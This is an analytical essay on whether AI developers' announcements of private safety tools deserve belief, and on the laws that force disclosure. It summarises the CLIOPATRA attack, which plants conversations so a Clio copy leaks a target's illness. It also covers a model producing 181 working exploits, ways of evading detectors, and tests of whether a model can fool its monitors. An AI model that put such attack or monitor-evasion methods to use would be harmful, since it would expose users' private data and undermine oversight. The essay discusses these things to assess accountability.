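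### What others lose

Smaller developers have to build the missing safeguard, buy another or do without. Mavroudis thought gpt-oss-safeguard would be useful to small companies that could not train such a model themselves. A small developer that wants something like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers can follow the published method, but it would have to generate its own harmful examples and find people to spend thousands of hours attacking the result.

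Researchers lose the chance to find faults that the developer has missed. Tamkin and colleagues show what such faults can look like. They used Clio to check Anthropic's own safety classifiers and found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing how much damage a monster could do. The classifiers also flagged only 31% of a group of conversations in which users sought role-play without limits on sensitive themes. Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered this, because it required access to both the classifiers and the conversations. Other companies' classifiers probably have similar faults that nobody has published.

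The public loses the use of the tool. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson was "gratified" that the EU's law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools. People whom a detector flags also lose the chance to test it. A pupil accused because of OpenAI's detector cannot run it on essays written years before ChatGPT existed, which would be an obvious way to show that it makes mistakes.

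### How much a description passes on: Clio

Developers sometimes keep a tool but publish its method, and publishing the method can make up for some of what others lose. Anthropic did this with Clio, which finds patterns in large numbers of conversations without anyone having to read them. Anthropic described Clio in December 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

Clio first has a model summarise each conversation, leaving out private details. It converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar ones, and discards groups that come from too few people. Another model gives each remaining group a title and a description, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the right categories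 94% of the time. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops some of the privacy steps so that authorised staff can trace a pattern back to accounts. Anthropic used this method to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

Outsiders have rebuilt Clio. *Kura*, a free software library, describes itself as a simple reproduction of the paper. In *Show HN*, Phylliida (2025) announced a version that runs on a user's own computer and published its results for about 400,000 conversations. The blog post *Using Language Models to make sense of Chat Data without compromising user privacy* presents a simpler version that leaves out the check for personal data and most of the original prompts. The post also notes that Anthropic had not disclosed exactly how many groups Clio sorts conversations into. Outsiders could build working tools without this detail, but their versions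 may group conversations differently from Anthropic's.

The description of Clio was also good enough for outsiders to find a serious weakness. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real conversations from a public collection. By planting conversations, they got the system to reveal a target's illness in up to 65% of cases, knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom. They reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and told them about measures it was exploring. They had chosen Clio because comparable systems at other companies were not documented well enough to test. Anthropic's openness therefore brought it some bad publicity that more secretive rivals avoided, but also an expert examination of its privacy protections.

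The description of Clio did not give other researchers access to Claude's conversations, so those who rebuilt the tool had to use public collections, which contain more casual and creative chat than Claude's real traffic. The difference mattered in 2026, when Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR study roughly 250,000 conversations each through the original tool. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection, and Anthropic reports that some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations.

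Clio was an easy case, because it consists of general-purpose models, a standard grouping method and written instructions. A description is worth much less when the tool depends on a secret or on data that outsiders can't get:

| Tool | What outsiders can build from the description | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Clio | A similar working tool | Claude's conversations |
| Claude's text watermark | A watermark and detector with a key of their own | Anthropic's key, so they cannot check Claude's text |
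| Constitutional Classifiers | Classifiers based on their own written rules | Anthropic's training examples and live traffic |
| Nuclear classifier | Very little | The NNSA's warning signs |
| CSAM image classifier | Very little | Training images that are illegal to possess in most countries |

### A detector that works only while it is secret

Suppose a detector recognises fake videos almost perfectly because every video generator leaves the same tiny flaw. Once the people who build generators learn about the flaw, they will remove it within a week, and the detector will be useless. The argument from evasion applies fully here. Nobody can publish the method without defeating the detector, and even a yes-or-no service for the public would soon reveal the flaw.

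Keeping a detector secret would not be enough to protect it, because using it also gives information to the people it catches. Leibowicz and colleagues note that a platform reveals most when it removes a video immediately, less when it acts later without saying which video was the problem, and nothing when it publishes only a total. The holder would have to save the detector for cases like a fabricated video of a candidate just before an election, and not act on most pranks.

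The company behind the most popular generator would be a poor choice to hold the detector. It would have to expose fakes made with its own product, and it could make the detector useless by improving its generator. A government could probably keep the secret, but it might be making fakes itself, or might want to dismiss genuine footage of its own abuses. Newsrooms need the detector most, but there are many of them. If each holder has a 2% chance of leaking the secret in a year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 82% with ten holders and only 36% with fifty.

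Leibowicz and colleagues suggest sharing the strongest detectors with a few trusted organisations and weaker ones with many more, which would refer the most harmful cases to the trusted few. The imaginary detector would be best held by a single small body, independent of governments and AI companies, that takes cases from newsrooms, courts and election authorities. People would have to accept its verdicts without an explanation, and many would understandably refuse. The body could persuade some of them by promising to publish the detector and all its past verdicts as soon as generators no longer have the flaw, so that anyone could rerun the old cases and count the mistakes.

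Few real tools work well only while they are secret. People can already remove OpenAI's text watermark without seeing the detector, and secrecy doesn't make a detector more accurate. In Facebook's contest for fake-video detectors, the model that did best on real users' videos was right only about 65% of the time, even though nobody had made those videos to fool it.

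## Whether an announcement deserves belief or only earns reputation

A developer may have a good reason to keep a tool private, but outsiders cannot tell from that reason whether the tool works. They have only the announcement to judge by. Its credibility is how much it should raise a reasonable listener's confidence in the developer's claims.

An announcement can be sincere without being credible. Anthropic believed that its biological-weapons classifiers covered all the traffic that mattered, and for eleven months it was wrong. Credibility also differs from reputation, which is what people think of the developer in general. A company with a good reputation can gain from an empty announcement, and figures that anyone can check can be credible even if nobody trusts the company that published them.

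### How far belief should move

Suppose a listener thinks a developer's new tool has a 50% chance of being good. Suppose also that developers announce 90% of their good tools and 60% of their poor ones, because an announcement brings favourable press either way. Out of 100 good tools and 100 poor ones, the public hears about 90 good and 60 poor. An announcement should therefore raise the listener's estimate only from 50% to 60%.

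If outsiders would soon expose a poor tool, developers might announce only 10% of the poor ones. The public then hears about 90 good tools and 10 poor ones, so belief that an announced tool is good rises to 90%, even if the wording of the announcements hasn't changed.

| | Good tools announced | Poor tools announced | Chance that an announced tool is good | Chance that an unannounced tool is good |
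|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of exposure | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 20% |
| Exposure deters poor tools | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% | 10% |
| Exposure also deters some good tools | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 83% | 36% |

The strength of an announcement as evidence depends on how much likelier it is for a good tool than for a poor one. It is 1.5 times as likely in the first row and 9 times as likely in the second. A sceptic who gives the tool a 20% chance of being good should raise that estimate to 27% in the first case and 69% in the second. Ten newspapers repeating the announcement should not raise the estimate further, because they would have repeated it for a poor tool too.

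These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because outsiders rarely learn about unannounced tools. But the calculation shows why it is useful to ask whether a developer with a poor tool would have made the same announcement.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. If their interests differ, the sender reveals the truth only roughly, and the closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything when their interests are identical, but the messages are useless when their interests are directly opposed.

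For example, suppose a detector's detection rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the developer wants a school to believe it is 10 points higher than it really is. The school cannot rely on exact figures, because the developer would inflate them. But it can learn something if the developer only says "weak" for rates below 30% and "strong" for rates above. The school will assume 15% or 65%, the middle of each range. A developer whose true rate is 30% wants the school to believe 40%, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two words. Developers below 30% prefer "weak" and those above prefer "strong", so neither group gains by using the wrong word.

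The school can learn no more than those two words. If the developer wanted the school to be too optimistic by 25 points or more, the school would learn nothing even from them.

A developer that announces "95% detection" and faces no risk of exposure therefore tells the school little more than if it had said "strong". Adding a false positive rate would not help, because the developer could make up that figure just as easily. In practice, developers usually face some risk, since employees can leak the true results and false public statements can bring penalties. Developers are probably much more likely to select their best true figures than to invent false ones.

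### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how an action can be convincing when words are not. Milgrom (1981) summarises the idea in *Good News and Bad News*, writing that talented workers use higher education to signal their talent to employers. Suppose a degree raises a person's lifetime pay by $100,000. It costs an able student $75,000 in fees and effort, and a less able student $150,000 because the work is much harder. Only the able student enrols, so employers can infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

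A degree can signal ability because it is harder for less able students to earn. A large safety budget is weak evidence that a tool works, since a developer can spend as much on a poor tool as on a good one. Inviting the public to attack the tool is better evidence, because a poor tool is likely to fail quickly and embarrassingly. Anthropic took that risk when it opened its Constitutional Classifiers to attack for a week in 2025. Some participants got through, but the invitation still showed more confidence in the tool than a press release would have.

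A detection rate published without a false positive rate is very weak evidence of a tool's quality, because a high rate is easiest to achieve with a tool that wrongly accuses many people. Keeping a tool private is not evidence of quality either, because developers lose the least by withholding a tool that nobody would have wanted.

### Silence as bad news

If a seller's statements are true and buyers can check them afterwards, buyers can also learn from what the seller leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a box that can hold 100 apples. If the seller does not mention a number, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers should assume exactly six.

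The same reasoning applies to error rates. If four developers have detectors with false positive rates of 1%, 4%, 7% and 10%, and none of them publishes its figure, a school that knows only the range would assume the average, 5.5%. The developers at 1% and 4% therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, the school would assume an average of 8.5% for the other two, so the developer at 7% would publish as well. The school could then infer that the one remaining developer has the highest rate.

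Milgrom reached the same result and specified that it requires free communication and buyers who can tell when the seller is withholding something. Buyers then adopt what he calls "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best response is to disclose everything. He also found that when buyers can take in only a few facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

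By this reasoning, if a developer gives a detection rate but no false positive rate, people should assume the missing rate is bad. Lack of space may explain the omission in a headline, but not on a web page.

### When silence is not bad news

The argument can fail when disclosure is costly. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a 1983 result by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia: firms facing a fixed cost of disclosure disclose only news above a threshold, which rises with the cost.

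Suppose a tool's value to outsiders is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and disclosure costs the developer 10. Developers whose tools are worth less than 20 stay silent, and outsiders value a silent developer's tool at 10, the average for that group. At exactly 20, a developer gets 10 whether it discloses or stays silent. If disclosure costs 30, the threshold rises to 60, and many developers with decent tools stay silent. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody gains by disclosing.

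A small cost does not always prevent full disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that everyone can still end up disclosing as long as the cost never exceeds how much more the news is worth than the worst possible news.

The drawbacks of disclosure depend on what a developer discloses. Releasing a detector can help people evade it, but publishing its error rates has almost no downside. A developer's refusal to publish error rates is therefore much stronger evidence that a tool is poor than a refusal to release it, which is only weak evidence.

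According to Richarson, Verrecchia later showed that firms with more precise information disclose more readily, because withholding it hurts them more. A developer that has tested its detector on 10,000 human essays therefore has less excuse for withholding the results than one that has tested only 50.

But a developer may be silent about its detector's false positive rate because it never measured it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that full disclosure breaks down when buyers do not know how much evidence the seller has and the seller cannot prove that it has none. Suppose that, among 100 developers, half have good detectors, half of each group have measured their false positive rates, and only the 25 with good results publish them. The 75 silent developers consist of 25 with bad results and 50 that never measured, half of whom have good detectors. A silent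 developer therefore has a one in three chance of having a good detector.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. A rule requiring developers to measure the rate would leave them no excuse for not looking.

The theory also assumes that people notice what developers leave out. Often they don't, so OpenAI could look worse than its silent competitors after publishing the weaknesses of its classifier for child abuse images. If buyers don't penalize silence, a developer with bad results still has good reason to stay silent.

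### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. The case is hard to judge because Mythos is a safety tool when a software company uses it to find and repair flaws, but a criminal could use it to break in.

According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mythos also turned flaws it had found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model.

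Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic gave no false positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She argued that withholding the model helped the company's "safety first" image, because Anthropic could present denying access, even to independent evaluators, as a public service. Ajder, another commentator quoted alongside her, disagreed. "I don't see this as security theatre," he said, and he thought the claims looked substantial.

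An essay on Schneier on Security takes a middle position. It calls the published evidence a "highlight reel" but treats the decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that Anthropic was serious.

Khlaaf was right that important figures were missing. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases. That figure measures how well Mythos judges the seriousness of a flaw, not how many false alarms it produced. Researchers who examined similar models found that an AI that catches nearly every real flaw may also report convincing but false ones in code that programmers have already fixed. The comparison with Anthropic's previous model shows rapid progress, but a security team deciding whether to replace its current tools would need a comparison with those tools.

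Her objection is weaker against the 181 attacks. A working attack proves that the flaw is real, however many false alarms came before it. The missing rate would instead show how much expert time each discovery takes.

The choice of recipients also made the main claim easier to believe. Software companies could examine the reported flaws in their own products, so about 50 organisations could have contradicted Anthropic if the flaws were imaginary, though they had a reason to stay on good terms with the company that controlled their access.

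Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back does not prove that the model was powerful. It looks like a costly signal because Anthropic gave up sales, but withholding a weaker model would have cost it fewer sales. Anthropic also kept using Mythos itself, and Charnock and colleagues note that the company reported an average fourfold gain in productivity among its staff.

The security company Aisle later reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. This supports the claim that AI can find such flaws and weakens the claim that Mythos was unique, though a flaw is easier to find once somebody has reported where it is.

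In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended within days, citing national security. Fable 5 has since returned to service. The order hurt Anthropic commercially, so it is hard to dismiss as publicity, and it shows that officials took the danger seriously, though they may have relied partly on Anthropic's own account.

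In April, a reasonable person should have been fairly confident that Mythos could find serious flaws, less confident that it was far ahead of everything else, and undecided about how often it raised false alarms. None of the later evidence establishes that rate.

### Safetywashing and the developer's motives

Khlaaf's remark about Anthropic's image comes close to an accusation of safetywashing, which means presenting work as a gain in safety when it mainly serves a company's image. A company can do this without making false claims. One of the Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers criticized companies for "safety-washing" when they promote their products as safer than the alternatives but the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

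Nearly every safety tool helps its developer's image a little, so the word "mainly" is important. Outsiders cannot observe motives, but they can ask what conduct each motive would lead them to expect:

| | If the developer mainly wants safety | If the developer mainly wants a good reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | It announces the tool when people can use it or need a warning | It announces the tool near a product launch, a scandal or a rival's announcement |
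| Choice of figures | It gives both error rates and the worst results | It gives the most flattering figure |
| Choice of recipients | It picks people who can use the tool or find its faults | It picks famous partners and avoids critics |
| Admission of faults | It reports faults early and in detail | It reports them vaguely, or after somebody else has |

In the scores below, +1 means the conduct fits a safety motive better, −1 means it fits a reputation motive better, and 0 means it fits both about equally.

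| Case | Timing | Figures | Recipients | Faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CSAM classifier | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| OpenAI's textGrain detector | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

OpenAI's announcement of its CSAM classifier most deserves belief, because OpenAI published the classifier's worst results and gave access to organisations that can find out how often its flags are wrong.

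OpenAI published textGrain's error rates and reported that detection falls steeply after editing. Its decision to give access only to approved organisations is ambiguous, because this makes evasion harder but also prevents unwelcome tests.

Anthropic highlighted its nuclear classifier's results on synthetic prompts, but it also admitted to false alarms in live use. It offered its approach to competitors, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to look safer than them.

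Mythos scores −1 because Anthropic published impressive successes without the false alarm rate. The recipients could repair the software at risk, which fits a safety motive, but they were also prestigious partners, and Khlaaf complained that independent evaluators had no access. On faults, the contractors' disagreements count in Anthropic's favour, but the missing false alarm rate counts against it.

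A one-point difference in these scores means little, and another reader could reasonably change several of them. Timing did not help distinguish the motives in any of the four cases. With textGrain, for instance, EU law set the date regardless of OpenAI's motive.

The two motives often lead to the same behavior. A developer that cares only about its reputation still wants a tool that works, because a public failure would be embarrassing. It will admit faults that outsiders are about to find, and it may publish weaknesses to look honest if its customers are careful. The most telling admissions are of faults that outsiders could not have found, such as the contractor traffic that never passed through Anthropic's classifiers. Even then, the company may have feared that an employee would reveal the problem first.

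A developer's motives also matter less than they seem to. A teacher who relies on a detector needs to know how often it is wrong, and an accurate error rate is just as useful if the developer published it out of vanity rather than conscience.

### What makes a disclosure informative

Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about models that they use inside the company for sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data. Their list covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Because some answers could help competitors or attackers, they suggest starting with four questions that bring large benefits at little risk:

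- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor for, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety measures are in place?
- What share of changes to the systems that train its leading models does a human expert review, and how?

Developers could answer most of these questions with vague assurances. Only the last one requires a number. The table compares vague answers with invented examples of informative ones, which a developer with poor safeguards could not truthfully give.

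| Subject | Vague answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | "We watch for concerning behaviour" | "The monitor raised 340 alerts last quarter; staff confirmed 12 and stopped the model in 3 cases" |
| Capabilities | "Our internal models are more advanced" | Scores for the internal and public models on the same named tests |
| Safety measures | "We have several layers of protection" | "An outside team made 200 attempts to get past the monitor, and it caught 171" |
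| Human review | "People stay in control" | "Experts read 64% of changes in full before approving them" |

Attempts to defeat a safeguard are especially informative because they could have produced a bad result. In their longer list, Charnock and colleagues ask whether developers have tried to get a model to fool its monitors consistently, through prompting, retraining or similar methods. That question should be among the first four. An account of how testers attacked the safeguards, including the successful attacks, gives outsiders some idea of how well they work, while a list of safeguards shows only that they exist.

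A fixed list of questions also makes omissions easier to notice. If every developer writes its own announcement, readers may not notice that one of them left out its false positive rate. A standard table would show that omission as an empty cell, which helps to meet Milgrom's condition that people can detect withholding. A fixed schedule has a similar benefit because it keeps the developer from choosing a flattering moment to report. Charnock and colleagues propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly.

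They acknowledge that outsiders may find the reports difficult to verify, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a published claim stays on record. A precise claim is much easier to contradict later than a vague one. For example, a leaked document showing that experts review 20% of changes would contradict a developer's reported figure of 64%, but it would not clearly contradict a claim that "people stay in control".

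Reports can still omit bad news to protect the company's reputation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could show sensitive findings to regulators or trusted reviewers in confidence, which may make developers more open. The public would then depend on the reviewers to say whether the findings were acceptable.

### Do safety scorecards reward statements or proof?

Few people have time to read system cards, so scorecards strongly influence which companies look safe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says its index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while Mistral came last with 0.33.

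Companies earn credit in the index for both statements and evidence. Four indicators use the results of safety benchmarks, most of them run by universities or non-profits, and another covers serious incidents and how the company responded. Others cover whether independent experts have tested the models or reviewed the company's own evaluations. But five give credit for signing or submitting something: a G7 report, an EU code of practice, safety commitments from a 2024 summit, a statement on superintelligence and the institute's own survey.

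The reviewers choose their own weights, so the exact effect of each indicator is unknown. If they weighted the indicators in each area equally, the five for signing and submitting would make up half of one area, or about 8% of the overall grade, and the four benchmark indicators about 7%.

The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer, or because answering gave the reviewers more to credit. Z.ai, which answered, took fifth place with a score of 0.88, just ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer and scored 0.87. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor safety practice. It also says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

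Companies without a safety framework of their own got some credit for signing general commitments, but one of the index's reviewers dismissed these commitments as generic. The index also concludes that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' conduct, and that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

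Promises to pause development show the risk of giving credit for statements. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's framework still received the highest grade, a B−, because the rest of it was more detailed than its competitors'.

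A scorecard could give each company two grades, one for what it has promised or reported and another for what outsiders have confirmed. If a company reported an impressive detection rate for an internal classifier, that would raise only the first grade until an outsider had tested the classifier.

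## Who can hold a developer to account for a tool they cannot see

The Future of Life Institute grades developers but cannot make them answer its questions. Four of the nine companies in its July 2026 index did not respond to its survey, and the worst penalty they faced was a lower score.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from bad publicity to a fine.

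A developer that announces a safety tool gives some explanation of it voluntarily, and can stop when the questions become awkward. If a journalist asks OpenAI for the figures behind its comparison of textGrain with other watermarks, OpenAI can decline. METR's reviewers got further with Anthropic's internal risk report, but Anthropic could have vetoed their review, and METR had no power to make the company change anything.

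Laws in California, New York and the European Union give public authorities some of the powers that journalists and reviewers lack. Some of these laws require developers to give outsiders access to a tool, while others require them to publish statements about safeguards they do not release.

### California's free checkers for images, video and sound

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires a developer to give the public a free tool for checking whether its AI system created or altered an image, a video or a sound recording. People must be able to upload a file or paste a link, and other companies' software must be able to query the tool directly. The developer must also put a hidden mark in its output for the tool to find. These duties began on 2 August 2026. They do not cover text, as Morgan Lewis notes in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), so they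 apply to pictures ChatGPT makes but not to essays it writes.

The act originally let a developer limit access only in response to "demonstrable risks" to the security or integrity of its AI system. A general worry that people might evade the checker would not have been enough. Senate Bill 1000, an amendment that became law and took effect on 30 September 2026, also allows reasonable limits "to prevent misuse of the tool for malicious purposes" (CalMatters, 2026). A developer could probably use this to cap queries from someone testing hundreds of altered fakes, but it would hardly justify closing the tool to the public.

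In other respects SB 1000 made the act stricter. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), explains that the act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users and now covers any system open to the public in California. Small developers can comply by sending users to another company's compatible tool. The amendment also renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name better describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's checkers, which look only for marks.

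Developers do not have to reach a minimum detection rate or publish the rate they achieve, though outsiders can measure it for themselves.

A developer that breaks the act owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If a company offered no checker for a year, the penalty would be about $1.8 million, which a large developer could easily afford. The total would be far higher if a court counted every unmarked image separately, and the wording does not clearly rule that out. Assistive technology for disabled people is exempt until 2029, and SB 1000 sets a penalty ten times as high for falsely presenting a system as such technology.

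Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for these penalties. A newspaper that printed a fake because a developer's tool missed it would have no claim under the act. It could send the developer feedback, which the developer must consider when trying to improve the tool.

### Text detectors under EU law

California's act influenced the EU's rules on marking. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, quotes the chairs of the group that wrote those rules, who called the act "instrumental" in helping them. Unlike California's act, the EU's rules also cover text.

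Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that they are "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and a later law gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

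The article does not specify who should be able to use a detector. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code, does specify this. Developers have a strong reason to sign it, because the European Commission accepts the code's measures as a way to show compliance, whereas a developer that does not follow the code has to convince the authorities in different countries that its own methods are adequate.

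Under the code, if the general public may see a developer's AI content, the developer must give them access to its detector. Ordinary text is an exception because its watermarks are less reliable. A developer may limit the text detector to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need", a group that includes regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups and educational organisations. The developer must not charge these users or limit how many queries they make.

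OpenAI has signed the code and decides case by case who may use its text detector. If it turned away a school in Dublin, the school could point to the code's list and complain to the Irish authorities, while a school in Toronto could only ask again. A pupil whose text is flagged is not on the list, but the code gives them some protection against a careless accuser. The school can download a digitally signed result, with the time of the check and a fingerprint of the text, which the pupil can ask to see.

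The restriction on text detectors is meant to be temporary and may last until "more reliable and robust detection mechanisms have emerged". It has no deadline, so a developer with a poor detector has a better excuse for keeping it private than a developer with a good one. OpenAI's frank account of how badly its detector performs on edited text also strengthens its case for restricting access.

Under the code, a developer that withdraws a detector has to replace it with another that is at least as good and still recognises older marks. OpenAI therefore could not drop textGrain's detector the way it dropped its public classifier in 2023.

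Until recognised benchmarks exist, developers can use their own documented tests to show that their marks and detectors are good enough, and regulators can review those tests. Regulators could then see error rates that the public has never seen, including those of Anthropic's text detector.

Even a conscientious developer would struggle to meet every requirement for marking text. Puccetti's study for the Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), found that no existing method is effective, robust, reliable and interoperable at once. Marks that survive heavy editing are easier to forge, because someone can change a text's meaning and leave the mark in place, while unforgeable marks, such as signed notes, are easy to remove.

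Puccetti suggested a central public website that would pass a text to every participating developer's detector. The code is less ambitious. It requires developers to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, and Freshfields lists a shared service as one option. This would help a teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay but doesn't know which one, provided that the developers give the teacher's school access.

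### Did the laws bring the detectors out?

Developers released most of their current detectors within a few months of a legal deadline:

| Date | Law | Developers' tools |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | No marking law yet | OpenAI opens a text classifier, which it withdraws in July |
| 2024 | The EU and California pass their laws | Google marks Gemini's text; OpenAI adds signed notes to images but holds back a text watermark |
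| 19 May 2026 | 75 days before the first deadlines | OpenAI opens its image checker |
| 31 July 2026 | Two days before the first deadlines | OpenAI adds audio and lets other companies' software query the checker |
| August 2026 | The California act and Article 50(2) begin to apply | Anthropic announces a text watermark for new models |
| 5 October 2026 | 58 days before the deadline for older systems | OpenAI announces textGrain and its restricted detector |

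The dates alone don't prove that the laws caused the releases. Public worry about fake images may have prompted both, and Google marked Gemini's text about two years before it had to. Developers' plans may also have influenced the rules. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company helped to develop the EU code. Lawmakers also gave older systems extra time so that developers could adapt. A deadline set to suit developers would fall close to a release even if it had no effect on that release.

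OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, which is better evidence of the law's effect. The company and the technology are the same elsewhere, so EU law is by far the most likely reason for the difference. OpenAI had also had a text watermark ready since about 2023 but had not used it.

The changes of 31 July also closely match the law's requirements. California's act requires a checker to handle audio and to accept queries from outside software, and OpenAI added both features two days before the act applied. The law probably had less influence on the original image checker, because OpenAI had been adding signed notes to images since 2024 and opened the checker well before the deadline.

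Anthropic says its text detector is open to eligible organisations "as required under EU law". The company had an incentive to blame the law, since some users resented the watermark. But its list of eligible organisations follows the code's list almost word for word, so it is very unlikely that Anthropic came up with the list independently.

The law has done much less to open text detectors to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic open only their file checkers to everyone, which is the minimum the rules allow. They might have made the same choice without any law, since text watermarks are less reliable, but no rule now pushes them to open text detectors too.

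### Statements about safeguards that stay inside

No law requires a developer to let the public test the classifiers and monitors it runs on its own servers. Lawmakers have mostly settled for requiring developers to describe these safeguards truthfully.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US law to require AI safety disclosures. Its fuller duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). Since January 2026, these developers have had to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

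SB 53 forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The ban therefore covers claims about Anthropic's classifiers against biological and nuclear weapons, but not claims about the detection rate of an essay checker.

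The ban also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the law is better suited to punishing lies than to uncovering honest mistakes. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not mention the gap in the company's biological-weapons classifiers. SB 53 was already in force, but Anthropic did not know about the gap, so a court would probably excuse the report if the company had reasonable grounds for what it wrote.

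Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers cannot see the redacted passages, but if a safeguard fails in 2028, investigators could find out what the developer wrote about it in 2026.

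Claims about other tools fall under ordinary consumer law. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI text detector as 98% accurate. Independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text. Testers could measure this because Workado sold the detector to the public. A regulator would find it harder to disprove a claim about a detector that only the developer can run, though it could demand the developer's internal test results.

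New York's RAISE Act is much like SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models answer to the Commission's AI Office. Those that follow a code of practice give the office their safety frameworks and reports on their models. The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as Mills notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). The office can request documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself. Of these bodies, it comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense, although the public sees little of what developers and the office tell each other.

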